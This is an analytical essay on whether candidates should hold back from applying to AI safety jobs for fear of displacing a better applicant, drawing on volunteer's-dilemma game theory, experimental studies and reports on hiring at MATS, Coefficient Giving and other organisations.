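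How much help a near-miss candidate gets probably depends on who rejected them. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, said they regularly searched its records of past applicants to fill jobs at other organisations. Several people it had turned down found work this way. One went to a think tank and soon afterwards to an influential role in the White House. A funder knows dozens of organisations that are hiring, whereas a small non-profit that recruits once a year may have no other employers to contact.

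Rejected candidates can also do well without a referral. Another contributor applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and received two offers, both for jobs that had not seemed a natural fit. Some organisations that had quickly rejected them later invited them to apply for more senior posts. But people whose search ended well are more likely to write about it on the forum than people who gave up.

An older discussion on the forum was more pessimistic, and used dollar figures to show how much depends on what the displaced candidate does instead. In its example, candidate A would be worth $500,000 a year to an organisation and candidate B $400,000. If B would do nothing useful elsewhere, A adds only $100,000 by taking the job, and would do better to earn to give if that meant donating $150,000. If B would find something almost as valuable, A adds nearly $500,000 and should take the job. By the test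 above, taking the job is better than donating $150,000 if B's alternative work is worth more than $50,000.

The contributor who gave these figures had once assumed that B would find something nearly as good. They now thought B would more likely than not be out of work for a long time, or keep an ordinary job and donate fairly little. Someone who had recently hired for a research organisation agreed. They had turned away many people they would have liked to employ, and feared that a candidate who narrowly misses out in one hiring round may keep narrowly missing out elsewhere.

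The evidence for AI safety in 2025 and 2026 is thin and mostly personal testimony. There seems to be no published study that follows rejected applicants and counts how many find other safety work, leave the field or go into capabilities. *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a LessWrong post, reports that rejection emails from safety organisations usually mention 400 to 700 applications for each job. It puts the odds at 0.25% at best, and the writer no longer knows what place the field has for them. Such discouragement is one way to lose people, but the post doesn't show anyone moving to capabilities work.

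It may not describe a runner-up either. Most of those 400 to 700 people are rejected early, while the runner-up has beaten nearly all of them and should have better prospects elsewhere. The discouraged writer is more like the person at the end of the chain who finally drops out, and who may never have come close to getting the job you took.

*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* suggests that organisations could recruit jointly, or keep rosters of candidates who have already passed a selection process. Either would make it easier for a runner-up to find another safety job, though neither would create more jobs for the candidates ranked below them.

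Without better figures, nobody can say whether the runner-up's chance of going into capabilities work is above or below a third in a typical round. The chance must vary by role, since a machine learning engineer can move into capabilities work far more easily than a policy researcher or an office manager. Candidates know much more about their own fallback, and sometimes that is enough to decide. Someone who has their own funded project, or who would otherwise make large donations, may have good reason to leave a job to someone else. The software engineer who closed the page had only a vague idea of doing other useful things. If that meant staying in an ordinary job and giving little away, their fallback was worth close to 0. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, they should then take the job unless the runner-up had at least a five-in-six chance of going into capabilities work.

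## What happens when many candidates hold back for the same reason?

Leaving a job to someone else makes sense only if someone else suitable applies. The engineer expected a few dozen stronger candidates to apply, but some of them may have held back because they expected someone like the engineer to apply. Candidates can't see who else has applied, so they never find out if they were wrong about the competition.

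### Two suitable people and one role

Suppose that only two people, Ruth and Sam, could do a particular safety job, and that they would do it equally well. Both want somebody to do it and neither minds who. Filling the role is worth 100 units, and each application costs 1 unit of the applicant's and the employer's time. The total depends on what both of them do:

| | Sam applies | Sam stays out |
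|---|---|---|
| **Ruth applies** | 98 | 99 |
| **Ruth stays out** | 99 | 0 |

If Sam applies, Ruth does slightly more good by staying out, and the same goes for Sam if Ruth applies. But if each stays out because they expect the other to apply, nobody applies. This is a *coordination problem* because each person's best choice depends on the other's, and they can't decide together.

The two possible mistakes differ enormously in size. If both apply, they waste 1 unit. If neither does, they lose 99. Ruth should therefore apply unless she is more than 99% sure that Sam will. More generally, if *b* is the value of filling the role and *c* is the cost of an application, she should apply whenever:

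chance that nobody else suitable applies × *b* > *c*

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this problem its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). The paper describes a game for any number of players in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but if nobody does, they all lose. Each player's best choice therefore depends on whether anyone else volunteers.

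Suppose *N* people each gain *b* if at least one of them applies, and anyone who applies gives up *c*, which is less than *b*. The ideal outcome is for exactly one person to apply, but strangers have no way of agreeing who that should be. If everyone follows the same rule, each person has to leave the decision partly to chance, staying out with some probability *q*. In a symmetric equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own *q* while the others keep theirs.

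Someone who applies gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays out gets *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people stay out too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). In equilibrium, the two choices must be worth the same, or everyone would switch to the better one:

*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so each person stays out with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). Nobody applies if all *N* of them stay out, which has a probability of (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If applying costs a tenth of what filling the role is worth, the results are:

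| Suitable people | Chance that each applies | Average number of applicants | Chance that nobody applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 2.3 | 8.9% |

Having more suitable people makes it more likely that none of them applies. For any one person, the chance that all the others stay out is *c*/*b*, or 10%, however many others there are. But each person is more likely to stay out when the group is larger, so the chance that nobody applies rises towards 10% as the group grows.

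A *c*/*b* of 0.1 is high for a job application. Suppose someone spends 10 hours applying for a job that would take 4,000 hours over two years. If an hour is worth about the same in both, *c*/*b* is about 0.0025, and it is probably still below 0.01 after adding the employer's time. The chance that nobody applies is always lower than *c*/*b*, so candidates who know how many suitable people there are would leave the role empty less than 1% of the time.

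### Wrong guesses about the crowd

Candidates rarely know that number. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.01 and exactly three people are suitable, but each of them believes the group is larger and expects the others to believe so too:

| Number of suitable people that each believes there are | Chance that each applies | Chance that none of the three applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
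| 30 | 15% | 62% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 87% |

If there really were 100 suitable people, and they knew it, the role would get no applicants only about 1% of the time. But if candidates wrongly believe the pool is that large, the role can stay empty almost nine times in ten.

Candidates can easily overestimate *N*, the number of people who could do the job well, because the 400 to 700 applications that safety organisations mention in their rejection emails include those from people who couldn't. A candidate who hears of 500 applicants and assumes they are all serious rivals may be wrong by a factor of 100.

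Being unsure how many other candidates there are is a reason to apply. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, proved that more uncertainty about the size of a group either raises the equilibrium rate of volunteering or leaves it unchanged, as long as the average size stays the same. The possibility of being in a very small group, where one volunteer is likely to be decisive, outweighs the possibility of being in a large one. They tested this on 438 people in Bonn. People who knew they were in a group of three volunteered with an average probability of 41%. This rose to 53% when the group might have two, three or four members, and to 61% when it might have one, three or five.

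You can use the same reasoning without solving any equations. If *c*/*b* is 0.01 and you think there is a 2% chance that you are the only suitable person considering the job, applying is worthwhile whatever you expect other candidates to do, because that chance alone gives an expected benefit of 0.02*b*, which is twice *c*.

### How often does nobody step forward?

Real groups usually do better than the formula predicts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each member of a group received €10 if at least one of them volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when it cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. But all 16 groups with 15 or more members had one. The formula predicts a volunteer in only about half of groups that size at €5 and a fifth at €8.

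*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that fewer of the larger groups had no volunteer. The paper explains this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If everyone has a small chance of volunteering for reasons outside the model, a large group will probably contain somebody who does.

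*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment on the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help someone when others could do it instead. One person steadily lost money until somebody else paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most people who were alone with the victim paid at once. With two potential helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer still. Yet victims in the larger groups got help sooner and more often. This outcome depended on differences between people. About 30% of participants never helped, so a victim with only one potential helper had about a 30% chance of being paired with one of them, but the chance that all four potential helpers in a group were such people was less than 1%.

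Waiting was also less risky than it is for a job candidate, because everyone could see that the victim was still losing money. A candidate sees no comparable sign unless the employer extends the deadline or advertises the job again.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of a group, and asked who would give up $1 or $4 to help that person. Depending on the cost and on whether the donor would get public credit, between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, which makes sense only for someone who would rather help than leave it to someone else. Another 15% to 38% seemed willing to help only as a last resort. Between 12% and 19% volunteered partway through the 30 seconds allowed. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that some of these people wanted to be the donor but didn't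 want to take the place of anyone who wanted it more, which is close to how the engineer felt about the job.

A safety job attracts people far more than a chance to give away $4. It brings a salary, colleagues and a career, and most applicants want it for themselves as well as for the world. Employers can also approach people directly. The volunteer's dilemma leaves out these personal benefits and direct recruitment. Both make it much less likely that nobody will apply, so the dilemma's percentages are not forecasts for real vacancies.

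The game also leaves out differences in ability. One volunteer is as good as fifty, so all that matters is whether anybody comes forward. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that their eager volunteers are enough to overcome free-riding "unless widespread participation is needed". Hiring often does need it, because an employer wants to find the best person it can, and that takes many applicants. The main risk is therefore that the employer gets plenty of applications, but none from some of the best people.

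### Who is missing from the pool?

The forum member who kept hearing the argument suspected that the next-best candidate is often not applying either. If so, hiring has a bystander effect, in which candidates leave the job to someone better who is also holding back. The member also thought that job advertisements often made this worse by stressing that the employer hires only the very best. People who already doubt themselves will read that as a reason not to apply, whether or not they are among the best.

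How much the employer loses depends on whether reluctance to apply is related to skill. The hiring model with 100 suitable people and a *reliability of selection* of 0.25 gives a rough answer, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

| Who stays out | Expected ability of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 |
| The less confident half, if confidence tracks ability as well as self-ratings of work skills usually do | 1.27 |
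| Half of the candidates, regardless of ability | 1.12 |
| Half of the ablest tenth | about 1.0 |
| All of the ablest tenth | about 0.5 |

If the less confident half stay out and their doubts are about as accurate as usual, the employer does no worse and has only half as many applications to read. This holds only if confidence correlates with ability at about 0.2 or more, and the typical figure for work skills, 0.22, is barely above that. The forum member had the impression that the correlation among reluctant candidates was roughly zero. In that case the employer would lose 0.13 standard deviations (the third row). In a job where output is very unequal (log-normal, with a sigma of 1), the person hired would produce about 12% less.

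The losses are larger in the last two rows. Losing half of the strongest tenth of candidates, about five people, harms the employer roughly twice as much as losing fifty at random. No survey shows that the strongest candidates are the most likely to hold back, and the forum member didn't think they were. But the argument probably appeals most to people who think hard about the consequences of their work and care more about the job getting done than about doing it themselves. A safety organisation would want to hire people with those qualities, but it can't consider them if they don't apply.

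### Does "what if everyone did this?" bind one person?

The engineer can accept all of this and still point out that one more application would barely change the overall result, and that staying out doesn't make anyone else stay out. It may be bad if everyone reasons this way, but the engineer doesn't decide what everyone does.

In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan showed that a group can do badly even when each member does the best they can, given what the others do. In his example, two people can each push a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has made the best choice given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the result from 6 to 0, but together they have missed the 10. Regan concluded that people should look for others who are willing to cooperate and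 do their part in whatever plan is best given how everyone else will behave.

A vacancy has a different structure from Regan's example. If neither Ruth nor Sam applies, either could have raised the result from 0 to 99 by applying alone. Both were wrong about what the other would do, so both made a mistake by the ordinary standard of doing the most good given what others do. Regan's example is closer to a new organisation that needs two founders, each of whom would be wasting their time without the other.

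The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate deliberately. But she rejects some critics' claim that effective altruism must treat groups as agents in their own right and can't reason only about what each individual should do. On her view, the engineer can ask what the other candidates are likely to do, how they might respond, and whether there is any way to coordinate with them, without also asking what "the AI safety community" ought to do.

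80,000 Hours calls the mistake of leaving out those responses *single-player thinking*. A single player predicts what everyone else will do, treats it as fixed, and looks for the best remaining opportunity. The alternative is a *portfolio approach*, in which you list the best roles open to the whole community, work out who would ideally fill each one, and choose the option that brings the community closest to that allocation. Single-player thinking favours a job that nobody else would do, whereas the portfolio approach can favour taking a job that someone else would have filled, if that frees them for work that suits them better.

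*The value of coordination* describes a case from 80,000 Hours' own hiring. Several candidates for a research post worried that they were replaceable and did not join. The job went to Robert Wiblin, who was probably better than any of them, so on that comparison alone they were right to stay away. But Wiblin had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague had to spend half their time replacing him, and the project they had been working on had to look for a new director. If one of the other candidates had taken the research post, neither disruption would have happened.

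Donors create a similar problem when each waits to see whether someone else will fund a good charity, because fundraising then drags on and takes up the time of the charity's leaders. 80,000 Hours suggested that donors split the charity's funding gap in proportion to their budgets, or that each fund anything above an agreed standard without waiting. Candidates can't split a job, but they can do something like following an agreed standard by applying for any role that seems good enough and letting the employer, who sees all the applications, choose among the applicants.

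The portfolio approach works only to the extent that other people respond to what you do. A physician considering retraining for AI safety raised this objection in a forum comment. In the physician's example, Ann is well prepared to work on cause X and Ben on cause Y, but Ann thinks Y is 1,000 times as urgent and Ben thinks the same of X. By both their standards, it is best for each to stay where they are. But Ann will probably never meet a Ben making the same decision at the same time, and her staying in X won't keep anyone in Y. The physician concluded that following your comparative advantage could be a good norm for a community but poor advice for one person, who would do better by their own standards to switch.

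Todd replied that this was basically right. He said people should give weight to comparative advantage to the extent that the community shares their values and responds to their choices. If nobody will change career in response, he said, they should go back to whichever option looks best overall.

Ann and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by their own standards by switching, whatever the other does, and both lose when they both switch. Ruth and Sam have no such temptation, because they want the same thing. In fact, when everyone shares the same aim, the best rule for the group is also the best rule for each person in it. If each of *N* people stays out with probability *q*, the total good they do is:

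*b* × (1 − *q*^*N*) − *c* × *N* × (1 − *q*)

The total is highest when *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, which is also the equilibrium condition. So when 20 equally able strangers share an aim and *c* is a tenth of *b*, the best they can do still leaves an 8.9% chance that none of them applies. If *b* were instead a private benefit to each person, such as €10 in an experiment, each person would ignore the other 19 people's gains when deciding whether to volunteer. The group would then do best by reducing the chance that nobody volunteers to about 0.4%.

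A candidate who shares the aims of the others therefore has no separate duty to do what would be best if everyone did it. Asking what would happen if everyone held back is still a useful check on the candidate's beliefs. The engineer decided not to apply after reading an advertisement that many similar people also read. If the engineer found the argument for holding back persuasive, some of them probably did too, so fewer strong people will have applied than the engineer assumed. That makes applying more worthwhile, even for someone who cares only about their own effect.

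Unlike a single candidate, a career adviser can influence many applications at once. If an adviser persuades 50 of 100 suitable readers to leave a job to the others, the adviser has halved the pool of suitable applicants, even though each of the 50 was right that their own application would hardly have mattered.

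## Do AI safety roles go unfilled?

The engineer assumed that the non-profit would hire somebody. That is premise 2 of the argument, and how likely it is to be true depends on the kind of job. In late April 2026, a newcomer to the field reviewed every document they could find on AI safety hiring from roughly the previous three years. They concluded that the field has plenty of early-career researchers but too few senior researchers to supervise them, and that it also struggles to find experienced operations staff and grantmakers, the people who decide where donations go. The reviewer warned that most of the evidence comes from a handful of organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and the funder Coefficient Giving.

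### Junior research

Newcomers usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, spending a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, and found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of these programmes, reports accepting about 3%. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of rejections for each fellowship. The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a forum comment headed *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

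MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the following summer. Mentors advanced 519 to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list, one for every two offers. MATS has about 100 mentors, so some may have had nobody on the waiting list, but for most people who turned down an offer, MATS would probably have found a replacement within days.

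The replacement would probably have been about as good. Applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of earlier MATS fellows, depending on the cohort (MATS, 2026). A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. These figures understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones, because they cover only people MATS accepted, who differ less from one another than applicants do. But they are a fair guide for comparing the last person to get an offer with the first person on the waiting list, since the two have similar applications. Premises 2 and 3 are both well supported here.

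Concerns about displacing another candidate are less justified at other fellowships. The reviewer found that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, even while rejecting more than nine in ten applicants. An extra fellow at one of these takes nobody's place. A candidate worried about displacing someone therefore needs to know whether the programme is full as well as its acceptance rate.

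### How can a post stay empty when hundreds apply?

A programme that rejects people while it has places to spare is using *threshold hiring*, which means taking everyone above a set standard and nobody below it, rather than filling a fixed number of posts. If someone above the standard doesn't apply, nobody takes their place, because everyone else who was good enough is already in. In the surgeon formula, the replacement's impact is then zero, so the person's counterfactual impact is everything they achieve in the job. That is an upper limit, because their salary and their manager's time could have gone to something else.

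Many employers combine the two methods. They have one post, but would sooner leave it empty than hire somebody below their standard. If each of *n* applicants has a chance *p* of meeting the standard, and the chances are independent, then:

chance that the post stays empty = (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of applicants who meet the standard | Chance of an empty post with 100 applicants | Chance of an empty post with 500 applicants |
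|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 98% | 90% |

If only one applicant in a thousand is good enough for a post, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 applicants will be, leaving the post empty. Likewise, a candidate who is good enough and has 500 rivals has a 61% chance of being the only one who is. The engineer can infer almost nothing about replaceability from having several hundred rivals without knowing how many of them the employer would be willing to hire.

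Some jobs stay unfilled by mistake, because employers see candidates' scores rather than their ability. A high standard makes the errors worse. If the *reliability of selection* is 0.25, as in the earlier example, an employer that accepts only the top 1% of scores rejects about seven in eight of the people whose true ability is in the top 1%. The employer may then sincerely report that almost nobody was good enough.

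### Senior researchers and research managers

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and reported overall impressions rather than counts. Most of the interviews were about technical research.

The interviewees said the field is selective because it has too few supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organisation can't take on many people who need training. It waits for candidates who can choose their own problems and work largely alone, and it relies most on recommendations from known colleagues who have worked with them. Some of the larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get approval for the posts.

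On this account, the queue of juniors and the scarcity of seniors have the same cause. One more person able to supervise shortens the queue, because several juniors can then start. The reviewer made a similar point about research managers, who help other researchers plan and finish their work. They are especially hard to find, and they needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. That "hundreds of people want to work in AI safety" is a poor reason for a research manager not to apply, since the manager could help bring some of those people in.

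Interviewees also expected demand to shift further towards experienced engineers, who get more out of AI coding tools than beginners do because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Organisations thought they would need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

Senior engineering jobs building safety measures into products at the frontier AI companies are different. They require knowledge of the company's own systems, so the companies mostly move existing staff into them. If an outsider didn't apply for one, it would probably still be filled.

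MATS trains people for these employers and ended its account of the interviews by asking for donations, so it benefits if readers believe the field needs better-trained people. But MATS mostly trains junior researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for junior researchers to find work, which makes this part of its account more believable.

### Policy

There seem to be no good public figures on policy hiring. The reviewer counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work and guessed that several hundred people finish one each year. At least a few had unfilled places, although most received plenty of applications. At MATS, 445 of the summer 2026 applicants chose policy and strategy as one of their tracks, and 17 of them got an offer.

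Later in a career, formal requirements reduce the competition. Government posts may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and the work usually requires living in Washington or Brussels. The few governance interviewees MATS spoke to said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how agencies or legislatures work, and that people learn this mainly by working in them. A candidate with the required citizenship and five years in a ministry competes with far fewer people than the number of applications suggests.

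### Operations and field-building

People in AI safety use *generalist* loosely for anyone whose job is neither research nor policy. The term covers operations, such as finance, recruitment and running programmes, and field-building, which means bringing people into the field and helping them find their place there. The reviewer had heard anecdotally that many generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Finance and legal posts seemed easier to fill because organisations can hire for them from outside the field. Heads of operations seemed hardest to find, and an organisation without one may be unable to hire anyone else.

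Two people who were trying to move into such jobs looked into this more closely. They approached about 20 organisations, heard back from 12, and based their first findings on seven interviews and one written reply. One interview was a second conversation with someone they had already interviewed, so the eight accounts come from at most seven people, mostly in field-building and governance. The two also acknowledged that they had started out wanting to set up a fellowship for generalists, which gave them a reason to find a shortage.

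The interviews gave mixed evidence on whether roles go unfilled. Several interviewees had run open hiring rounds that brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. There were plenty of motivated juniors but few people with years of experience elsewhere. But the leader of one small research organisation said hiring was not among its main problems, since it had just filled its operations vacancy through a personal recommendation. Personal connections were the most reliable way to get hired almost everywhere.

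The employers also disagreed about what they were looking for. Some put commitment to the mission first and expected to teach the rest, while others put professional skill first and assumed that anyone willing to accept the pay was committed enough. So employers who say "almost nobody meets the bar" may be applying different standards, and a candidate one organisation rejects might suit another.

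A second round of 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, produced evidence for both sides. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 people in every hiring round looked ready to go further, which is evidence against the view that almost nobody is good enough. But another organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Interviewees also reported that some employers openly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire.

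*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the job search from the candidate's side. Marais, a freelance web designer, had spent six months taking courses and redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations without pay. Career advisers had confirmed that the field needed such skills, but Marais had not yet found paid work. One commenter replied that if demand for generalists were really so great, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and that people should at least say the shortage is of *highly skilled* generalists. A hiring manager in the same discussion wanted to say this but couldn't find the right wording. The manager thought "senior" would put off talented young people and "highly skilled" would mostly screen for confidence.

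### Grantmaking, where an employer ran short of applicants

Employers have an incentive to say they lack candidates, because saying so takes little effort and may attract someone better. Their actions are better evidence, especially reopening a hiring round or extending a deadline, as the largest funder in the field did in May 2026.

In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world made grants for AI safety, and that they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, which had about $1 billion to allocate during the year, then tried to hire ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists, with applications due by 17 May. Alex Lawsen, who had listed the fear of being replaceable as a common career mistake while at 80,000 Hours, was helping to recruit for these roles. In *More on Deferral*, Lawsen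 (2026) worried that they would go unfilled and mentioned a $5,000 bonus for referring a successful candidate. Coefficient Giving then extended the deadline by a week "due to insufficient applications" (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026).

The extension shows that the pool was smaller than the employer wanted, but not how many posts, if any, stayed empty. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also said that applying could change how many people Coefficient Giving was able to hire. This is close to pure threshold hiring, and it makes premise 2 doubtful for anyone good enough to get an offer.

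The blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell why organisations short of grantmakers couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell answered that they needed fairly senior people who were focused on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Alexander replied that the advertisements should say so, because otherwise organisations appeal for applicants and then reject large numbers of them. But stating that requirement might deter suitable junior candidates. Hazell has described a post at Coefficient Giving as his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and one of its technical grantmakers has written that junior grantmakers can help too.

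Others questioned whether about 50 grantmakers is a small number for a field of perhaps 1,400 people. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it is better to compare that number with how many people *could* be working in the field if someone funded them, since much of the job is finding founders for projects that don't exist yet. Coefficient Giving also wanted recruiters for that work, and in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* it again expected to be limited by the number of qualified applicants.

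Most of this testimony comes from one employer and people close to it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also describes capacity as scarce, but it discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer.

### The dispute over a shortage of talent

Many rejected applicants find talk of a shortage hard to believe. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours applying to MATS, reaching a work test and getting no offer. In July 2025 the complaint started a long argument on the EA Forum. Ball (2025) reports in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* applying for about 25 roles in effective altruism since January. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one had attracted more than 1,200. Ball concluded that supply far exceeded demand, that most applicants could do most of these jobs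 well enough, and that organisations should hire people they already knew of before paying for a full open round.

Some replies disputed the numbers. One commenter was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were automated or hopeless. An 80,000 Hours employee had run five hiring rounds there, which each received between 91 and 137 applications. Others thought each side was right about different jobs. Someone who hired researchers knew of tens or hundreds of people they would gladly hire, but found it much harder to recruit anyone who could set a research strategy and carry it out alone.

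A survey asked leaders in the movement how much more valuable their first choice was than their second. The median answer was $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball dismissed this because there were only seven respondents. Another commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of the position's value, which would mean that the runner-up achieves two-thirds as much as the first choice. The commenter thought the true gap was considerably smaller, especially for junior posts, because employers have seen what their first choice did in the job but can only imagine what the runner-up would have done. The earlier hiring model also gave a smaller gap. With a reliability of 0.25, the first choice's lead was about 20% even in a job where output is very unequal.

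The best figures on reopened hiring rounds come from Animal Advocacy Careers, an organisation that helps people find work in animal protection. It published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers advertised 18% of those a second time, compared with 2.5% of the rest. But these figures don't cover AI safety, and the organisation used known skill shortages to decide which jobs counted as high-impact, which explains part of the difference. Even among the high-impact jobs, employers advertised more than four in five only once.

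In February 2026, *80,000 Hours says we need more people* resumed the argument by asking why organisations with money to spend don't create more jobs, if the problems are so pressing and so many exceptional candidates want to work on them. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board answered that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills or knowledge a role requires, and that organisations can't easily manage more people. The writer replied that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired fast, accepted imperfect candidates and trained them, and that if management limits hiring, more money should go into managers and training.

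Both could be right, because a problem may need many more people than its organisations can currently supervise. In that case, most juniors who hold back would change very little, since the same number would be hired without them. The field would lose the most when people who could run a team hold back.

### What happens when fewer people apply?

In an ordinary labour market, employers with fewer applicants usually still fill the post, but more slowly and with somebody who fits it less well. In *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes*, Ziegler (2026) studied 1.2 million vacancies that Austrian employers filled between 2002 and 2019. Popular jobs differ from unpopular ones in many ways, so Ziegler used mass layoffs to isolate the effect of the number of applicants. When a firm lays off a large part of its workforce, other employers in the same district and industry get more applications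 for reasons unrelated to the jobs they offer.

The average vacancy took 51 days to fill, and the person hired stayed about 14 months. A one-standard-deviation rise in applications filled the post about three days sooner, kept the new employee about two months longer, and lowered starting pay by 3.1%. Ziegler attributes the longer stays to better matching, rather than to workers staying in unsuitable jobs for lack of alternatives, because most of the improvement came in the first months, when bad matches tend to end.

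One extra applicant has a tiny effect. Ziegler could count only the applications made through the public employment service, which he estimates were roughly 18% of the total. When the results are scaled to all applications, one more application fills the post about two hours sooner and lengthens the new employee's stay by about a day and a half. This agrees with the hiring model, in which one extra average applicant does very little good.

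The study can't show how often posts stay empty, because it includes only filled ones. Most of the jobs also required no more than vocational training. Its theory is more useful here than its percentages. Ziegler models an employer who sees applicants one at a time and hires the first whose quality exceeds a minimum, *R*. The employer sets *R* at the point where hiring that person is worth exactly as much as keeping the post open:

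value of hiring someone of quality *R* = value of continuing to search

More applicants make waiting more attractive to an employer, so its standard, *R*, rises. *R* falls when leaving the post empty does more harm. The table of empty posts treated *R* as fixed, but here it can change. If many suitable people hold back, an employer that badly needs somebody will eventually lower its standard, and the loss will be a weaker hire rather than an empty post.

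The pandemic comparison implies that AI safety organisations set their hiring standard, *R*, too high given their belief that time is short. They might defend the standard on the grounds that a weak hire would use up scarce supervision. Whichever is right, a candidate has to take the standard as it is. A candidate who holds back leaves the job to a weaker person if the employer would lower its standard, and may leave it unfilled if the employer would not.

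The non-profit will probably find an engineer if it can train a junior one. But if it needs somebody who can build its tests without supervision, it may find very few such people among several hundred applicants. The table gives rough judgements, mostly based on interviews and anecdotes, for candidates who would meet the employer's standard.

| Role | Will someone else suitable fill it? | Main reason |
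|---|---|---|
| Place on a leading research fellowship | Very likely | MATS had one person waiting for every two offers |
| Junior research job | Likely | Many fellows compete for the few posts that seniors can supervise |
| Safety engineering on a frontier company's products | Likely | Companies mostly move their own engineers into these jobs |
| Finance, legal or junior operations | Likely | Employers can recruit outside the field, and motivated juniors are plentiful |
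| Programme management or field-building | Uncertain | Hundreds apply, but employers disagree about who is suitable |
| Policy job with few formal requirements | Uncertain | Public data are very thin |
| Policy job that needs government experience or a particular citizenship | Less likely | Few applicants qualify |
| Senior research or research management | Less likely | Employers hold out for people who can work alone and supervise others |
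| Head of operations | Less likely | Few candidates combine long experience with knowledge of the field |
| Grantmaking | Less likely | Coefficient Giving extended its deadline, and the number of hires depended on who applied |
| Fellowship with places to spare | Unlikely | The programme would probably leave the place empty |

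## Does telling everyone to apply create its own problem?

The engineer's fifth premise was that applying takes up the candidate's time and the employer's. One application seems to take little time. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* estimates that a first form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, and that people can easily spend longer deciding whether to fill it in. Michael and Akash add that it is very hard to predict which jobs you'll be offered, and that applying doesn't commit you to accepting. They admit that their yearly targets, 20 applications for people looking for work and 5 for everyone else, feel "pretty made up", and they think 50 would probably be too many.

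Michael, who has served on several hiring committees, guesses that employers would be glad to hear from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of taking the job if offered it. If those chances are independent, one such applicant in 500 is a great fit who would take the job. Assessing a two-hour work test takes about ten minutes, according to the post, so an employer that tested all 500 would spend 83 hours finding that person. That is little time compared with the 4,000 hours the person will then work there, so an employer can sincerely want more applications. But the candidates would spend far more time than the employer, with 1,000 hours on the tests and another 250 to 1,000 on the forms, and nearly all of them would get nothing for it.

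Amber Dawn, a freelance editor who has worked with AI safety organisations, finds that the times stated on application forms are often "wildly" too low. The stated time is sometimes 10 minutes, when any writing from scratch is likely to take at least an hour. One mid-career professional who broadly followed the advice to just apply burnt out halfway through and became choosier. They found a job after five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours of work. Michael later wrote that some people had probably taken the advice too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but thought the post had still been a useful nudge.

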